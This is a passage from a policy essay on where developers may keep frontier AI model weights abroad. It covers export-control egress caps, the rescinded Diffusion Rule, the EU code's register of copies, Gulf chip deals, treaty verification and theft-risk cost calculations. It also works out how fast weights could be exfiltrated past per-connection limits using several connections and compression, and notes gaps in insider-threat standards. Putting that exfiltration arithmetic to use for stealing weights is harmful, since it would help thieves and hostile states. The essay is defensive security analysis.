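Paragraph 15 required the operator to work out how much data each interface legitimately needed to send and to cap its egress at that rate. If the rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API with a fixed set of commands, such as submitting a prompt and receiving an answer.

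Extracting a 1 TB model in six months takes about 63 KB a second. The hypothetical site discussed earlier sends 4 MB of answers a second, so its customers would have had to go through such an API, but a maintenance connection limited to 60 KB a second would not have needed one. The paragraph applied this test to each interface separately and didn't mention compression. A thief with eight connections just under the limit could extract the file in 23 days, or in about a day and a half if they could also compress it 16-fold. This is a worst case, because the operator still had to monitor each connection and limit it to the speed its legitimate use required.

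The three paragraphs don't mention confidential computing by name. A site could probably have met the conditions even if its administrators could technically read the weights, and the security of the weights would then have depended heavily on the vetting.

### From announcement to rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to start complying with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department didn't formally repeal the rule, so it stayed in the federal regulations.

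In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the announcement. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new regulations. Commerce should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned that Commerce had done more than choose which cases to pursue, because it had told its staff not to enforce the earlier rule against anyone.

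GAO's decision didn't make Commerce enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury advised that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A developer that sent weights abroad in 2025 was therefore relying on a press release that might not protect it under a later administration. Greenberg Traurig reported that, despite the pause, Commerce still required licenses under an older rule for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in any country.

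On November 19, 2026, Commerce published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 was removed, although some of the chip provisions survive. The United States therefore no longer has an export category for AI weights, but Commerce can still restrict particular models, as the June order shows.

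The new rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals the computing power of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, but shipments to American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American developer can therefore still equip a site in Singapore, and the rule sets no conditions for the weights the developer puts there.

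Congress has also focused on chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location checks could help a developer or regulator confirm that a machine is still in the right building, but they would not show which weights it holds.

### A register of copies in Europe

The European Union asks developers to know where their weights are but does not tell them which countries to use. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that the Act classifies as capable of causing large-scale harm. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

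Companies that sign this chapter have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders without state backing. For weights they haven't published, they should, under the code, keep an internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored, limit physical access, and use encryption and confidential computing. They can use other measures that achieve the same aims.

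To patch or recall every copy of its weights, a developer needs a register of where they are kept. The register might also reveal a forgotten backup, but it wouldn't make a weak site any safer. A regulator would also need the register to check compliance with any location rule. Because it is internal, outsiders normally can't use it to see where a company's weights are.

Like the American rule, the code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

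### Terms agreed with the Gulf states

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, including the Abu Dhabi campus where OpenAI and G42 planned their cluster. Commerce said the Emirates would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership that November. Commerce then approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

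The public announcements covered chips much more than weights and gave few details of the security requirements, so outsiders can't compare those requirements with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. For example, they can't tell whether an American has to hold the decryption keys or whether the host government has promised not to demand the weights. A negotiated agreement could include such a promise, but a US export rule can't bind a foreign government.

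In July 2026, Commerce went further and gave G42 license-free access to advanced American AI technology, despite allegations that the company had transferred technology to China, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Under the Diffusion Rule, Commerce would have presumptively refused to let G42 hold weights covered by 4E091. Commerce may have since learned something reassuring about G42, but it could equally have become more interested in sales and investment.

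### Confining weights so that a treaty could be checked

Keeping weights in a few places could also help countries verify compliance with an agreement to limit the use of advanced AI for purposes such as designing weapons or developing still more capable AI. Some researchers have proposed confining the weights of the most capable models to a few declared data centers, where inspectors could monitor how they are used.

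Inspectors would first confirm which machines were at a site and restrict its outside connections. Trusted devices would then log the work done there, and inspectors could check the logs by recomputing a sample of the work, much as a developer can recompute a model's answers to check for stolen data hidden in them. Inspectors might see only summaries, so that countries didn't have to expose their customers' conversations or the weights.

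Logs from declared sites are useful evidence of treaty compliance only if the weights aren't also running somewhere else. Even perfect logs from three declared sites would not record a fourth copy at a secret site, so checking compliance also depends on protecting the weights from theft. Each additional country hosting the weights would also have to admit inspectors, and if it later expelled them, the record would have a gap.

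Nobody can prove that no secret copy of the weights exists on a drive in a safe. But a copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a model for millions of users or thousands of automated researchers takes many chips and a lot of power, which are harder to hide. Chip tracking could therefore reveal large secret uses but would probably miss small ones. If a few answers were enough to help someone make a weapon, rules on where weights may be kept would offer much less assurance.

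Countries without a site would have to rely on the few that had one. They might accept that for a model used in weapons research, but probably not for one that runs their hospitals.

### Objections to location rules

The Diffusion Rule's country list offended many American allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, which excluded countries including Poland, Austria and Portugal. The European Commission objected to restricting chip exports to some members and not others. European cloud companies normally treat the EU as a single market, but under this rule a Polish company would have had trouble obtaining weights that a German competitor could hold without a license.

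Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reports that the American chip and technology industries also widely criticized the rule, while officials said it was necessary to stay ahead of Chinese competitors. Critics warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument is stronger for chips than for weights, since those countries could still use American models over the internet. It applies to weights mainly when the law in a customer's country requires the model to run there and no site there qualifies to hold the weights.

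A developer needed permission to put an encrypted copy of its weights on a Polish company's guarded server. Because published weights were exempt, it could have posted the same weights online without permission, for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. Commerce defended the exemption by arguing that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that open models benefited small companies and safety researchers. It also noted that no published model was then known to have used at least 10²⁶ operations in training. The law already exempted published information from these controls, and developers that spend heavily on a secret model seldom want to publish it.

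The more serious problem is that the control would have weakened as open models improved. A Chinese company could have raised the threshold by publishing a strong model, which would have freed American closed models from the license requirement. Lifting the requirement makes sense if the open model can do everything the closed ones can, but the rule ranked open models by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a closed model with a similar overall score might still be much better at hacking or biology.

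Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. If a developer finds a method that needs a third as many operations, it can build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. Regulators could test models for dangerous abilities instead. But a developer knows its compute budget before training starts and would learn the test results only afterward, perhaps after it had chosen its serving sites.

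An export rule also does not cover weights kept in the United States. A poorly guarded data center in Virginia needed no license to hold the same model, and the rule's conditions might have made some foreign sites safer than domestic ones. A security standard for every copy, with extra conditions where the host country poses a particular danger, would match the risk better. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create such a standard, because export controls cover what leaves the country.

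Any such rule would be hard to enforce. A developer can copy weights to another country over an ordinary network connection, while chips are easier to track because they pass through customs and fill visible buildings. The Diffusion Rule relied on developers to classify their own models correctly and on outside assessors to visit the sites they knew about. The Capitol Forum reported that the head of Commerce's export control office considered its enforcement staff too small. A large developer that could lose contracts would probably obey anyway, and shared minimum standards would at least stop competitors from undercutting one another by using cheaper, less secure sites.

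## Weighing an uncertain risk against the gains from serving abroad

With the Diffusion Rule gone, a US developer mostly decides for itself which countries get a copy of its weights. It can estimate what a new site would earn, but it can only guess at the chance of a theft there. What matters for the decision is the site's marginal risk, meaning the risk with the site minus the risk of whatever the developer would do instead. It has three realistic alternatives:

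- It can serve the same users from home. This keeps the weights away from the host state, but customers who must process their data locally can't use the service.
- It can put a weaker model at the foreign site and run the best one at home, so that a theft abroad costs less.
- It can leave the users to rivals, or to open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run. The users may then end up with a company that guards its own weights less well.

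Serving from home lowers the risk only if the developer can guard the extra chips better there.

### The price of distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second. A request sent over 10,000 km of fiber takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, and the answer takes another 50 to come back. Equipment along the way adds more delay, so the round trip takes at least 100 milliseconds.

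A user normally waits that long only once per answer, because the words then arrive in a steady stream. Opening a new encrypted connection typically takes two more round trips, which brings the delay to 300 milliseconds, but software can avoid this by reusing an open connection. The delay adds up for agents, which call the model many times per task. The table assumes that the agent's program runs near the user and waits for each reply before making the next call.

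| Use | Time with a nearby site | Added by 10,000 km | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-second answer | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1% |
| An agent making 200 two-second calls | 400 seconds | 20 seconds | 5% |
| An agent making 200 half-second calls | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 20% |
| A voice assistant that starts replying after 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 25% |

A developer can avoid most of the agent's delay by running the agent's program beside the model, so that only the task and the result cross the ocean. That doesn't work if the agent has to keep opening files on the customer's machines. Even then, few people would mind if an unattended job took seven minutes instead of six minutes and forty seconds. Distance alone is a weak reason to put the best model abroad, except perhaps for voice and for agents that make many quick calls. Local data laws and a shortage of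 power at home are better reasons.

### A decision with invented numbers

The developer in the earlier example has a 2% shared risk and one ordinary site, which gives it a 2.49% yearly chance of theft. A second site with its own yearly chance of theft q raises that total by q × (1 − 0.0249), or 0.49 percentage points if q is 0.5%. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion, the second site increases its expected loss by $98 million a year.

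Suppose a developer would earn $400 million a year after expenses by running its best model at a local site abroad. Serving the country from home, in a building with spare capacity, would earn it $250 million, because some customers need local processing. Running a weaker model at the local site and the best one at home would earn it $330 million, and a theft of the weaker model would cost it $2 billion.

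| q at the foreign site | Average theft cost with the best model there | Net gain, best model abroad | Net gain, weaker model abroad | Net gain, serving from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $380 million | $328 million | $250 million |
| 0.5% | $98 million | $302 million | $320 million | $250 million |
| 5% | $975 million | −$575 million | $232 million | $250 million |

Each of the three options is best in one row. Nobody has measured q well enough to say which row applies to a real site, so a developer could defend any option by picking a value of q that favors it.

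The developer also shouldn't use only the most likely value of q. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that q is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The most likely cost of having the best model there is $20 million a year, but the average is $211 million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the site is weak. On those odds the weaker model is the best choice. A perfect audit that revealed q beforehand would be worth about $45 million in the first year, because the developer could then place its best model at a good site and stay out of a bad one. Real audits are less reliable and worth less, but the calculation suggests that inspecting a site first is often a better use of money than arguing over the estimate.

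By the same arithmetic, security measures that halve q at a site holding the best model save $10 million a year if q starts at 0.1%, $49 million if it starts at 0.5%, and $488 million if it starts at 5%. If sending the developer's own technicians to do repairs halved q and cost $30 million a year, it would pay off at starting values of 0.5% and 5% but lose money at 0.1%.

### Losses nobody can undo or price

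A developer can close a site after a bad year, but it can't make stolen weights secret again, so it has a reason to wait that the yearly averages leave out. If better hardware or a better estimate of q is likely within a year, waiting gives up a year of extra profit but leaves the developer free to open the site later. The averages also count a small chance of losing $20 billion the same as a certain cost of $98 million a year. A company that could survive the loss might accept that equivalence, but one that would go bankrupt should be willing to pay more than $98 million a year to avoid the risk.

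The $20 billion covers only the developer's loss. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals or banks, other people would lose money too. Suppose they lost $200 billion. The site with a q of 0.5% would then cost the developer and everyone else a total of $1.07 billion a year, eleven times what the developer counts, and a site that looked profitable would do more harm than good. Outsiders can also benefit from a site. A hospital, for example, may get far more value from a model than it pays for it, so leaving out their gains can make a site look worse than it is.

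Very large disasters are even harder to include in the cost calculation. If one theft in a thousand led to $10 trillion of damage, that possibility alone would add $10 billion to the average cost of a theft. If the odds were one in a hundred, it would add $100 billion. Nobody could tell from records of past thefts which of these odds is right, yet the difference can determine the result of the calculation. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum level of security for the most dangerous models, and to use the calculation only to choose among sites that meet it.

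### Which work belongs abroad

Brookings asks "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions", and under what conditions, because it doesn't think a blanket yes or no to foreign AI infrastructure is useful. It is most worried about sites used for developing frontier models, which includes running inference for researchers' own experiments. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds such sites, funds the research, though Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views.

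Sorting sites by workload makes sense when the workloads involve different secrets. A research site may hold unreleased models, training data and the methods behind them, while a site that serves customers may hold only a finished model. But a thief who wants a released model's weights can take them from either site. To account for theft, the developer therefore has to sort sites by which weights they hold as well as by how they use those weights.

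There is a case for keeping the strongest models at home, because thieves want the newest model most and the latency figures suggest that most foreign users would hardly notice if it ran in another country. The developer could still put older or smaller models abroad for voice assistants and for customers with local data rules. In the invented example, it would give up $70 million out of $400 million in revenue to keep the most valuable weights away from foreign governments and landlords.

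The case for keeping the stronger model at home and serving it remotely is weaker where the law bars customers from using a remote model. A bank that must process its records locally would have to use the weaker model, however good the connection. The case also depends on the developer having enough power and a well-guarded building at home.

### The allies' case for assured access

Countries without a leading AI developer also risk losing access to the best models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that this access is becoming part of national cyber defense. Attackers can get capable AI through stolen accounts, jailbreaks and open-weight models, so an ally that loses access may face AI-assisted attacks while its defenders work without capable AI. After the June 2026 order took Fable and Mythos offline, the French president said European governments couldn't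 build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis was enough for Europe, an ally for decades, to build its own system, Galileo. Allies can't easily do the same with AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. They therefore recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, use at least two suppliers, and keep an open-weight model on machines they control. They estimate that such machines cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

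A London site controlled by an American developer wouldn't provide that guarantee. In June, customers of the big cloud platforms lost the models along with everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer. For a closed model to stay available in Britain after such an order, someone there would need the decryption key and permission to keep using it. That arrangement would also expose the weights to the host state more than any other. A treaty could reduce this conflict if the United States promised Britain continued access and Britain promised never to demand the weights, neither of which a developer can promise by itself.

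The guarantee also matters less if open-weight models are good enough for defense. Much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from fixing basic weaknesses in its important systems than from training its own model.

### Pushing the risk somewhere else

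If a developer stays out of a country, people there will still want AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal tools, smuggled chips and suppliers outside Western rules, which makes their activity less visible. The paper is about restricting open-weight models, but a similar argument applies to closed ones.

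Gomes cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made things worse overall, since some people presumably gave up or used less.

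For closed models, the argument depends on which service the developer withdraws. If it only declines to store weights in a country, most users there can still reach the same model over the internet and have little reason to leave. Many countries have no suitable site. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found public cloud regions in 39 countries, and GPUs in only 30 of those. The customers most likely to leave are those whose data can't cross the border, and a weaker model hosted in their country may keep many of them.

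Leaving a country's users to a rival increases overall risk only if the rival is less careful. A developer can argue, sometimes correctly, that its own site would be safer than a competitor's. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, the country ends up with several sites instead of one.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A thief gains little from stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead of closed models over open-weight ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

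The gap grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. A thief who had copied Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would therefore have had them about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score.

Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. The research organization Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, and reports that open models are improving faster than closed ones on that measure.

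The gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking ability matters more for the harm a stolen model could do. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it only matched one nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

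More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, so someone who stole the weights behind Mythos and Fable on their release day would have had a lead of about five months in this kind of hacking.

The shorter these leads are, the less a slow theft is worth. In the earlier invented example, an intruder needed 18 days to copy the weights through eight sites' network connections at once, or 145 days through only one. With a five-month lead, the fast theft would give the thief about 130 days of advantage and the slow one almost none. With a 64-day lead, the model would already be out of date when the slow theft finished.

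A single score can hide large differences, though. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of 41 recent browser flaws in which it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. A stolen closed model would still have been much more useful for that kind of attack. The published gaps also leave out private models, which may be further ahead.

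The extra harm from a theft fades once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, though the abilities themselves remain just as dangerous. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get today's best abilities without safeguards, and a theft takes away some of that time. A theft could do less damage than an open release of the same model, because it gives the weights to one group rather than to everyone. But a capable state with a secret copy could still do a lot of damage in five months.

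A serving site doesn't become safer as its weights age if the developer keeps replacing them with new ones. The developer could hold each new model back from foreign sites for a while, but local customers would then have to wait for every new model. If the developer has a five-month lead, a delay of two and a half months would halve the advantage left to a thief. If the cost of a theft fell in proportion, the delay would save as much as halving q, or $49 million a year at the site with a q of 0.5%.

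### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that calls for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for protection | Its recommendation on theft for the industry |
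|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

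Anthropic says it can't commit to the last column unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The requirements rise with the model's abilities and depend on who might attack, but the table has no separate standard for copies kept abroad, even where the host state is likely to steal the weights.

For models that automate research, Anthropic says that groups bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to be treated as threats to one another's weights. This condition doesn't directly address location, but if it applied to governments, a developer could worry less about a host state that had accepted such a regime, provided someone could check that the state complied.

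ASL-3 security doesn't have to stop some of the people a host state could recruit. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2025 revision that excluded all "state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Before that, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones. A technician who copies a drive because the local intelligence service threatens their family could be a state-compromised insider. ASL-3 may still make that theft harder, but a developer can meet the standard without being able to prevent it.

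### A tiered scheme and its weak points

These proposals fit together into a scheme that decides where weights may go by how far they are ahead of what anyone can download.

| Tier | Which weights | Where the developer keeps them | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those well ahead of open models in a dangerous ability | A few sites at home, or in an ally that has promised by treaty not to demand them | Security near SL4; everyone else uses the model over the network |
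| 2 | Those with a small lead | Foreign sites run by the developer or a vetted cloud company | Decryption key at home, approved machines only, one egress limit across all sites |
| 3 | Those that open models match in every dangerous ability | Any country where the developer can legally operate | Ordinary commercial security and a register of copies |

A model would move down the tiers as open models caught up with it in hacking, biology and AI research, whatever its general score. Fable 5 would have started in tier 1 in June 2026. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the underlying model on some hacking tests, but the developer would have had to test the other dangerous abilities before moving Fable 5 to tier 3. The tier also has to be assigned to the weights rather than the product, so Fable and Mythos, which share the same weights, would always be in the same tier.

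The developer would probably run those tests itself, and it would earn more if it found that its model had only a small lead. Outside testers could help, but they might need weeks, and the lead lasts only months. A host state that wanted the newest model could also press for a lower tier once the developer had built an expensive site there.

Under a scheme that keeps the newest models in the developer's home country, a hospital abroad that has to process records locally would always have an older model than a hospital in that home country. If a competitor offered its newest model on local machines, the developer would lose the customer, and a copy of the competitor's newest weights would still be in the hospital's country. The scheme would therefore work better as a shared standard than as one company's policy.

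Serving the newest models only at home also leaves them all exposed to a blackout or a government order there. Foreign sites could keep older models running during a blackout if they could still get the decryption keys, so the developer would need a backup key service somewhere safe.

Finally, the scheme relies on other companies continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, no new models would reach tier 3, and the developer would have to choose between keeping its models at home for years and sending them abroad while they were still worth stealing.
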